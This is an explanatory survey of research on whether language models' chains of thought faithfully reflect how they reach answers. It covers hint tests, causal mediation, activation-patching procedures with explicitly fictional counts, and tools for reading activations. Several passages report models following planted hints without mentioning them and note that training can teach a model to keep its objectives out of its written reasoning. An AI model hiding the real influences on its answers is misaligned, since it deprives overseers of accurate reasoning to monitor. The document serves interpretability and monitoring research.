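Unlike the "Imagine" example, which is about a fact, this test used opinion questions, and the researchers wrote the tool call, so the models hadn't chosen to look anything up. Still, it suggests that a model might be less likely to mention a web page that named Yoko Ono than to mention a user who did.

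### Chains that fail the hint test but pass others

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A transformer computes many things in parallel, and a chain of thought, as a single line of text, has to leave some of them out. On their view, a chain of thought that omits an influence may still accurately reflect part of the process that produced the answer.

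They tested this on StrategyQA, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, three question sets they describe as multi-hop. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, or a black square. In three models of up to 8 billion parameters, the hint test flagged about 80% or more of the chains as unfaithful. They then ran two other tests on the flagged chains.

In the ellipsis test, they replaced the chain with three dots and left the hint in the prompt. If the answer changed, they counted the chain as faithful. In the unlearning test, they changed the model's parameters to make it unlearn one step of the chain, then asked it to answer without writing a chain. If unlearning any of the steps changed that answer, they counted the chain as faithful. They could use this test only when the model originally gave the same answer with and without the chain.

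The table shows the results for StrategyQA, the yes-or-no questions that require unstated facts. Each percentage is the share of testable flagged chains that the other test counted as faithful. The researchers didn't run the unlearning test on Qwen3 32B.

| Model | Hint | Flagged chains | Ellipsis test | Unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Professor | 68 | 18% | 84% |
| | Metadata | 57 | 39% | 81% |
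| | Black square | 78 | 29% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Professor | 83 | 0% | 0% |
| | Metadata | 156 | 0% | 3% |
| | Black square | 65 | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3 32B | Professor | 110 | 12% | – |
| | Metadata | 165 | 0% | – |
| | Black square | 51 | 47% | – |

Zaman and Srivastava report that, in some models, more than half of the flagged chains pass other faithfulness tests. On StrategyQA, only the unlearning test had a pass rate above 50%. The ellipsis test exceeded 50% on the other datasets, reaching 72% for Qwen3 32B on OpenbookQA with the black square.

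Neither test shows that the text gives the right reasons. The ellipsis test measures a form of dependence, and a chain can pass it because it contains a made-up fact that leads to the hinted answer. Some of the chains in the study included false statements after a hint. In another chain, the model interpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be kept clear. Such text may well have influenced the answer, but it misleads the reader more than leaving out the hint would.

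The unlearning test comes closer to measuring whether the chain of thought matches what the model uses, because it checks whether the answer the model gives without writing out its reasoning relies on knowledge stated in the chain. But the test is lenient. A chain passes if even one step is relevant, so longer chains have more chances to pass.

### Sampling more chains

If a chain leaves out the hint only because it is selective, another chain for the same question might include it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore sampled 128 chains per question and calculated the probability that at least one of k chains would mention the hint:

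faithful@k = average over questions of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

Here n is the number of chains that ended in the hinted answer, c is the number of those that acknowledged the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. If ten chains for a question end in the hinted answer and two of them acknowledge the hint, the score is 0.2 for a single chain, 1 − 70/210, or 0.67, for four chains, and 1 − 1/45, or 0.98, for eight.

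With the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B scored close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With metadata or black squares, the scores of all three hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, which they attribute to tight token limits. But they increased the number of chains, not their length, because models may stop early anyway and forcing them to continue could produce unnatural text. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, which is hard to explain by a lack of space.

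A rising score is weak evidence because the score can never fall as k grows, and it would rise in much the same way if the model mentioned hints at random. In the worked example, eight of the ten chains leave out the professor, and a user normally sees only one chain.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions were random, scores should grow similarly for every kind of hint, but the scores for metadata and black squares stayed almost flat. However, scores would also stay almost flat if the model mentioned those hints very rarely. If one chain in 1,000 mentioned the metadata, a sample of 16 chains would include a mention only 1.6% of the time.

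The model that judged the chains was also unreliable. In a sample of 100 chains that the researchers labelled by hand, it marked 14 as acknowledging the hint, but only five of them did (36% precision), and it missed 11 others that did (31% recall). It wrongly marked about 11% of the chains that didn't acknowledge the hint. If such errors were independent, a set of 16 chains with no acknowledgements would have an 85% chance of including at least one that the judge marked as acknowledging the hint. The judge can't have made errors this often with the metadata and black-square hints, because the scores for those were flat, but errors could account for part of Gemma's 0.9.

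Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests using only chains that contained no words from the hint, and the results barely changed, so the judge's errors mainly affect faithful@k.

### Does the hint act through the text?

A hint can influence an answer without appearing in the text in two ways. It can change what the model writes, which then leads to a different answer, or it can affect the answer directly. Zaman and Srivastava separated these routes with causal mediation analysis. They recorded one chain written without the hint, c, and one written with it, c_h, and combined them with the original prompt x and the hinted prompt x_h. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

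direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose that without the professor's remark in the prompt, the model writes a chain that names Cynthia and then gives "Yoko Ono" a probability of 5%. Adding the remark but keeping that chain raises the probability to 15%, a direct effect of 10 percentage points. Leaving the remark out but using the chain the model wrote when the remark was there raises it from 5% to 85%, an indirect effect of 80 points. Most of the remark's influence would then have passed through the chain, even though that chain never mentions the professor.

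With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was usually the larger of the two with metadata, while the indirect effect was usually larger with black squares. For Qwen3 32B with metadata, the indirect effect was negative, meaning that the chains written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely. The metadata presumably affected the answer in some other way.

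Some of the chains stated an answer, so part of the indirect effect may be copying. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Thought Branches* that copying isn't the whole explanation. They took chains in which a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model had followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it. They cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, removed the hint from the prompt, and had the model continue 100 times from each point. Across 40 questions, the hinted answer usually became more common gradually as more of the chain was kept, instead of jumping at one sentence.

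Any chain might gradually lead towards its final answer, so this rise alone doesn't show that the hint shaped the text. But the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, which suggests it reconsidered less. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning".

These results show why it matters whether researchers check for a mention of the hint or trace how the hint affects the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as unfaithful if the prompt affects the answer without going through the written reasoning. By that standard, a chain that never mentions the professor could still be faithful if the remark influenced the answer only through what the model wrote, even though the chain would fail the hint test.

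### How much must an explanation include?

Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must be relevant to the answer, the answer must depend on them, it must include all critical causes, and the reasoning should be sound. They don't expect it to describe every internal computation, and they accept that a model's actual reasoning may be flawed. But they argue that a chain of thought alone shouldn't count as an explanation, and that anyone who uses it as one should also report causal tests.

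Their concern is partly about how people use chains of thought. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument relied on the chain of thought reflecting the model's actual computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

In the blog post *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist sees no reason to demand that a model mention every influence on its answer, since people also leave out many influences when they explain a decision. The post also compares chains of thought with other ways of studying a network. Researchers don't conclude that internal features are useless just because other parts of the network can make up for an intervention on one. Nostalgebraist does expect unfaithful reasoning when training discourages a model from revealing what it is doing.

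One part of that argument failed, the post's original claim that the text stayed roughly constant in Turpin and colleagues' experiments while the answers changed. Nostalgebraist later called this account confused but kept the conclusion. As Barez and colleagues describe the experiments, the models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers, so the text changed along with the answer. The results therefore show that the text didn't mention the bias, but not that the bias affected the answer without influencing the text.

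Barez and colleagues give three responses to the comparison with people. In critical fields, we can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence. Training can teach a model to keep its objectives out of its text, whereas people don't normally learn to separate their thoughts from their words. Researchers can also inspect a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts.

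METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) asks instead whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR, which evaluates AI systems, thinks it might. A text could meet this standard without mentioning the professor.

### Applying the arguments to Lennon's two wives

The positions differ less about the "Imagine" example than their titles suggest:

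| Position | Main premise | Judgement of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Barez and colleagues | An explanation must include every critical cause | Unfaithful, because it leaves out the professor |
| Zaman and Srivastava | A text has to compress a parallel computation | Incomplete, but possibly faithful in what it states |
| Nostalgebraist | People's explanations leave things out too | Still informative about the reasoning |

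Compression is a poor reason for leaving out the hint. It explains why a text would omit minor influences, but the hint test counts only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Apart from chance switches, the hint caused the change in all of these cases. The model had room to write "the professor suggests Yoko Ono", which would have explained the choice better than much of what a chain of thought usually contains.

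Even a small influence can switch the answer, though, so a switch doesn't show how strong the influence was. If the model had been almost equally likely to name Cynthia or Ono, a slight influence would have been enough. The search for the performer could still account for nearly all of the reasoning, even though the professor settled the last step.

If the model would have answered "Yoko Ono" without the professor's remark, and the remark only made it more confident, then the remark is arguably not a critical cause. The chain of thought could therefore meet Barez and colleagues' standard without mentioning it. The same applies to a shortcut from the song title to Ono that supports an answer the bridge would have produced anyway. The hint test would not detect either case because the answer doesn't change.

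Barez and colleagues distinguish text that rationalises a biased answer, which they call "actively misleading", from text that leaves out a shortcut, which they call "lossy, not false". The Lennon text results from a hint, which would put it in the first group, but it fits the second better because the model did use Lennon and the text states nothing false about him. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between reasoning that asserts a wrong cause and reasoning that omits an important part of the decision.

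It isn't always easy to tell an incomplete explanation from a false one. Barez and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 as an example of a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues found that the network combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Unless the network also did that, the explanation was false as well as incomplete.

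Nostalgebraist is right that the Lennon text is informative, but a reader can't tell how informative from the text alone. The model might have identified Lennon first, then used the professor's suggestion to choose between his wives. But it might also have accepted "Yoko Ono" from the professor and named Lennon only to justify that answer.

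## How can the match be checked for a given model and question?

Text edits can test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, but checking for a match also requires access to the model's activations. The procedure below therefore starts with tests on text and uses activations only in step 6.

The worked example is the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula Hardaway. The edited versions replace Wonder with Bob Marley, so the target answer is Marley's mother, Cedella Booker. The experimenter also tests other songs in the same way to learn about more than one question. Nobody has run this experiment, and every count in the example is fictional.

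### Step 1: Choose questions whose hops the model knows

Each question needs one correct bridge and one correct answer, or the experimenter can't tell which answer an edit implies. "Imagine" is a poor choice for a question about the singer's spouse because Lennon married twice. Yang and colleagues left out facts with more than one answer and relations that tend to produce them, such as a person's children. They also avoided facts that change often, and yes-or-no questions, where it is hard to rule out guessing. Listing acceptable variants of each name beforehand, such as "Lula Mae Hardaway", also helps.

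The experimenter then asks the model about each hop separately, in several wordings. If the model can't name the singer of "Superstition" or Wonder's mother, its failure on the combined question doesn't show that it can't link facts. It must also be able to name Marley's mother, because otherwise it couldn't follow the edit in step 5 even if it relied on the written name.

Suppose the model knows all three facts for 150 of 240 candidate songs.

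### Step 2: Screen out shortcuts

Next, the experimenter deletes parts of each question and drops the question if the model still answers any shortened version correctly. If the model completes "The mother of the singer is" with Lula Hardaway, it is guessing a likely answer. If it completes "The mother of 'Superstition' is" the same way, it may have linked the song directly to her name. Yang and colleagues also deleted the whole first hop, which left prompts such as "In the year, the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of". In the example, the experimenter drops 38 questions and keeps 112.

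A question that passes this screen can still allow a shortcut. Biographies of Wonder mention both the song and his mother, so a model could have learned to associate them. The stricter document search used to build SOCRATES would probably have excluded this question. Such overlaps are common. In an earlier dataset of questions about celebrities, Yang and colleagues found that the subject and the answer appeared in the same document of a public training corpus in 85% of cases.

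Invented facts avoid the problem, but if the prompt supplies them, the test no longer shows how a model uses facts it learned in training.

### Step 3: Measure silent accuracy

The experimenter now asks for the answer alone and repeats the question many times, because chance affects each reply. A fill-in-the-blank format discourages the model from reasoning aloud, and the experimenter discards any reply that names the bridge before the answer. Hidden reasoning also has to be off. Some OpenAI models support a reasoning effort level of "none".

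To find out whether the model can reach the answer without writing out intermediate steps, the experimenter should use the answer-only prompt that works best, with repeated questions or other filler if they help.

Suppose the model answers the "Superstition" question correctly in 13 of 20 silent attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 82%, so the model can often answer this question without writing the bridge, but 20 attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often. For the full set, a question counts as "silently right" if at least half of its answers are correct. Some questions near that cut-off will be misclassified by chance, so the analysis is worth repeating with a different cut-off.

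### Step 4: Record the written bridge

Next, the experimenter asks the model the same questions and requests step-by-step reasoning. The experimenter saves the full text and marks every mention of the singer, including pronouns. If the answer comes before the first mention, the model can't have used that mention to produce it.

Ideally, the prompt doesn't tell the model to name the singer, because the model might then do so only to follow the instruction. The fixed layout that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane required has this drawback.

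In the example, the model names the expected singer and gives the right answer for 100 of the 112 questions, and it also answers 40 of those 100 correctly without a chain of thought. The other 12 can't be used in the editing test, but the experimenter should still read and report them, since a correct answer after a missing or wrong bridge may mean the model reached it another way. If the model often succeeds without a chain of thought but fails with one, the prompt is probably at fault. Yang and colleagues found almost no such cases.

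### Step 5: Replace the bridge in the text

The experimenter changes "Wonder" to "Marley" throughout the sentence that identifies the singer, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. They then count how often the answer changes to Cedella Booker, Marley's mother. In a second version, they ask for the answer immediately, so that the model can't correct the name in writing first.

A control keeps Wonder in place and adds an irrelevant sentence to the text, such as "Bob Marley was also making records at the time." If the model also answers "Cedella Booker" here, mentioning Marley is enough to produce that answer, so a flip in the main test wouldn't show that the model had used him as the bridge.

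Suppose that for "Superstition", 15 of 20 continuations switch to the target answer. In three others the model corrects the singer back to Wonder, and in the last two it names someone else. Suppose also that the answer follows the edit in at least half of the continuations for 70 of the 100 questions, but follows the control for only three.

### What the silent answers and the edits show together

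The table combines the results of steps 3 and 5. The counts are fictional, but the conclusions apply to any model.

| | Answer follows the edit | Answer doesn't follow the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent answer right** | 22 questions. Dependence: the written name can outweigh another route, but the model may not have needed it. Match: open, since the model may have found the same singer silently or used a shortcut. | 18 questions. Dependence: no evidence for it, though a second route or a repair could hide it. Match: still possible, if the text reports a singer the model used silently. |
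| **Silent answer wrong** | 48 questions. Dependence: the best evidence that text alone can give. Match: open, since the model may or may not have identified the singer before writing the name. | 12 questions. Dependence: the text helped, but perhaps not through the name. Match: no evidence either way. |

"Superstition" belongs in the top left cell. The model could often answer without the written name, but when the name was changed, its answer usually changed to match. Its original answer may have come from the text, from computation it didn't write out, or from both.

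For results in the bottom right cell, the experimenter should first read the continuations. If the model restored the original singer before answering, it may have depended on the name after all. If it didn't, something else in the chain of thought may have helped it answer.

No cell establishes a match, because neither test shows which singer the model had identified before it wrote a name. A wrong silent answer doesn't show that the model failed to identify Wonder either, since it may have identified him too late in the network to retrieve his mother's name.

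### Step 6: Find the latent bridge and patch it

If a model's weights are open, the experimenter can look for Wonder in its hidden states as it reads the question. The best places to start are the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and the end of the prompt, at every layer. Yang and colleagues did this with Patchscopes in Mistral 7B. They could read the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year, which fits the models' much higher silent accuracy on questions about countries.

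The experimenter should also search the same activations for Marley. A tool that finds Marley as often as it finds Wonder isn't detecting the bridge. Suppose the tool finds the expected singer for 66 of the 100 questions and the replacement singer for two.

A readable bridge may still be unused, so the next step is to change it. The experimenter records the activation at Marley's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Bob Marley", as Shi did with countries. A question about one of Marley's songs would be a worse source, because its activations might carry the song as well as the singer. Inserting the recorded activation in three different set-ups separates the possible routes:

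| Where Marley goes in | The written text | Fictional result for 100 questions | What a flip suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the phrase in the question | The model writes freely | The new singer's name appears in 61, and the answer follows in 57 of those | The latent bridge determines the written one |
| End of the phrase in the question | Fixed, with the original singer | The answer follows in 9 | The latent bridge affects the answer without a change in the text |
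| The singer's name in the reasoning | Fixed, with the original singer | The answer follows in 58 | The answer uses the written name |

Results like these would be good evidence of a match for most questions. The singer the model identified while reading determined the name it wrote, and the answer then relied on that name. If the text were a by-product, there would be many flips in the second row and few in the third.

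The second row could understate the silent route's effect because the unchanged name in the text competes with the inserted one. The experimenter should therefore also change the name in both places at once.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's controls apply here too. "Cedella Booker" should rarely appear when Marley's activation is inserted at a random position, or when the activation of an unrelated entity, such as Copenhagen, is inserted instead of Marley's.

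Another useful check is to insert an activation for Wonder himself from a different sentence. If this disrupts the answer, the patch is damaging the computation, which makes it hard to interpret other swaps that fail to flip the answer. For swaps at the written name, the replacement should have the same number of tokens as the original, or part of the old name may remain.

### Step 7: Compare paired results

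In the example, 70 of 100 answers followed the text edit (95% interval 60% to 78%) and 58 followed the swap at the written name (48% to 67%). The intervals overlap, but that isn't the right comparison, because both tests used the same questions. What matters is how often the tests disagreed. Suppose both produced a flip for 52 questions, only the edit did for b = 18, only the swap did for c = 6, and neither did for 24. With n questions, the difference and its standard error are

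difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

This gives a difference of 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 21. Treating the results as if they came from two separate sets of questions would widen the interval to −1 to 25, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that there was no clear difference. McNemar's test, which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used, also relies only on the disagreements and gives p = 0.02 here.

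The two rows of the earlier table contain different questions, so the comparison between them isn't paired. Answers followed the edit for 80% of the questions the model got silently wrong and 55% of those it got silently right, a difference of 25 points (interval about 7 to 43). We would expect this difference if the written name matters more when the model has no other route to the answer.

Several edits to one question aren't independent evidence. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane report a 76.9% flip rate with a margin of error of 2.8 points, the standard formula's result for 851 independent swaps. But those swaps came from only 224 questions, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. A simple remedy is to resample whole questions, with all their edits, when calculating the interval. For a claim about "Superstition" alone, the repeated samples are the right unit, but they aren't evidence about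 any other song.

### Tools for reading the bridge

Step 6 requires a tool that can find a name in an activation. The older options are the logit lens, trained probes and Patchscopes. Two newer tools produce ordinary sentences.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a pair of models trained together at Anthropic. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into a description of up to a few hundred words, and the reconstructor R tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Training minimises the average of

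‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so a description earns a better score if it lets the reconstructor get closer to the original. Nobody has to label what the activations contain. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classifications and predictions of nearby text. An experimenter can insert the activation from "the singer of 'Superstition'" into the oracle and ask who the person is.

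| Tool | What it needs | What it produces | How it can fail on a bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The model's output matrix | Scores for single tokens | Readings are poor in early layers, and many names have several tokens |
| Trained probe | Labelled activations for every possible bridge | A choice from a fixed list | There may be too few examples of each name, and the model may not use what the probe finds |
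| Patchscopes | A suitable prompt and the model itself | A short text | The reading model may supply the name from its own knowledge |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two more trained models | A long description | It often invents names and usually reads only one layer |
| Activation oracle | A specially trained copy of the model | An answer to a question | It guesses confidently, and the question may suggest the answer |

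The basic form of the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is limited to single tokens, like the logit lens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes a method for longer names. One of its checks swaps the activation while keeping the list of candidate names fixed, to see whether the ranking of the names changes.

When a tool uses a language model to read activations, the main danger is that this reader does the first hop itself. If an activation encodes only the title "Superstition", the reader can supply "Stevie Wonder" from its own training, even if the model under study never identified him. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested readers on facts such as a country's currency in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* With Llama 3.1 8B, a trained reader was right 64% of the time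 and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given only the text of the question, without activations. When the reader had learned facts that the other model hadn't, its answers often came from those facts.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the same concern, that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from it. The experimenter should therefore give the reader the plain question as a baseline. A reading that does no better than the baseline isn't evidence of a latent bridge.

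Facts absent from the reader's training data provide a stronger check. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the tastes and origins of 100 invented people, then tested oracles that had been trained before the models learned these facts. From the activations for "My name is" followed by a person's name, the oracles identified details such as favourite food about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained reader scored about 5% on the open models. The oracles must have read some of this from the activations, but with scores this low, failure to find a bridge is weak evidence that the bridge is absent. A probe wasn't a practical alternative, because each detail often applied to only three to five people.

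Autoencoders avoid leading questions, but they handle specific names poorly, which is a serious problem here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four autoencoders released by Anthropic and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. In one example, the text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead.

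Those percentages aren't error rates for bridges. A latent bridge is by definition missing from the question, so a correct mention of Stevie Wonder might count as unsupported. But the tool outputs made-up names often enough that the check for Marley in step 6 is still needed.

The training objective helps explain the problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe its role wrongly. For example, a description naming Ray Charles might get the reconstructor close to the activation for Stevie Wonder.

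Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that reconstructing activations more accurately doesn't always make their descriptions more useful. As a stand-in for multi-hop reasoning, they had Qwen3-8B answer maths problems with only a number, then checked whether the description of its last activation mentioned a plausible method. Such mentions became more common over the first 100 rounds of the autoencoder's training, then less common, although reconstruction kept improving. The choice of layer also matters, since in six models trained to hide a secret word, the autoencoder found the word more reliably in earlier layers than in the layer it had been trained on.

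An autoencoder offers a convenient way to test its own descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. An experimenter could replace Wonder with Marley in the same way.

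The tools also differ in how much computing power they need. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one H100 graphics processor. For an autoencoder on the larger Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training alone took a day and a half on 16 H100s. In step 6, the experimenter already knows which name to look for, so it makes sense to start with the logit lens or Patchscopes and confirm the result by patching. Autoencoders are more useful when the chain of thought names no bridge and the experimenter has no candidate.

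### Which models allow which tests

| Access | Possible steps | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies only | 1 to 4 | The written reasoning improves the answer |
| Ability to edit the model's reasoning | 1 to 5, and 7 | The answer follows the written bridge |
| Open weights | All | The written bridge matches one that the model represents and uses |

Several leading commercial models don't allow step 4 on their own reasoning. Anthropic tells developers that the thinking text they receive is a summary, "never the raw chain of thought", and many of its models omit even the summary by default. This is a change from 2025. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide *Differences in thinking across model versions* lists full thinking output for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only summaries for Claude 4 models, which return the full text encrypted. Customers who want to read the full text of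 Claude 4's thinking have to contact their account team, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*.

A separate model writes these summaries and could drop the bridge or add one that the original never named, so they aren't a reliable record of the written bridge. Editing a summary wouldn't help either, because the encrypted reasoning would stay the same. Anthropic has introduced "preserved thinking", which is meant to keep thinking blocks consistent during a conversation. Whether it applies depends on the model and on whether the developer's account was created before 31 August 2026.

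OpenAI's hosted models don't return raw reasoning, but its downloadable gpt-oss models do. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks services that run these models to include the raw text by default. Google's Gemini models return encrypted "thought signatures" in some uses, according to APIYI, a service offering access to many companies' models. APIYI also reports that GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, returns its reasoning in a separate field.

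An experimenter who can see a model's reasoning can't always edit it, because the model must continue from the altered text as if it were its own. This is always possible with downloadable models such as gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, because the experimenter controls the model's entire input.

For a hosted model, the best substitute is to turn off hidden reasoning, if the provider allows it, and ask for the steps in the ordinary reply. That text is complete, so step 4 works. Step 5 works only if the provider lets the experimenter write the beginning of the model's reply. If the edited steps must go in the user's message instead, the model may treat them as somebody else's notes. Even a clear result would apply only to the visible steps, since the model might use a bridge differently in its hidden reasoning.
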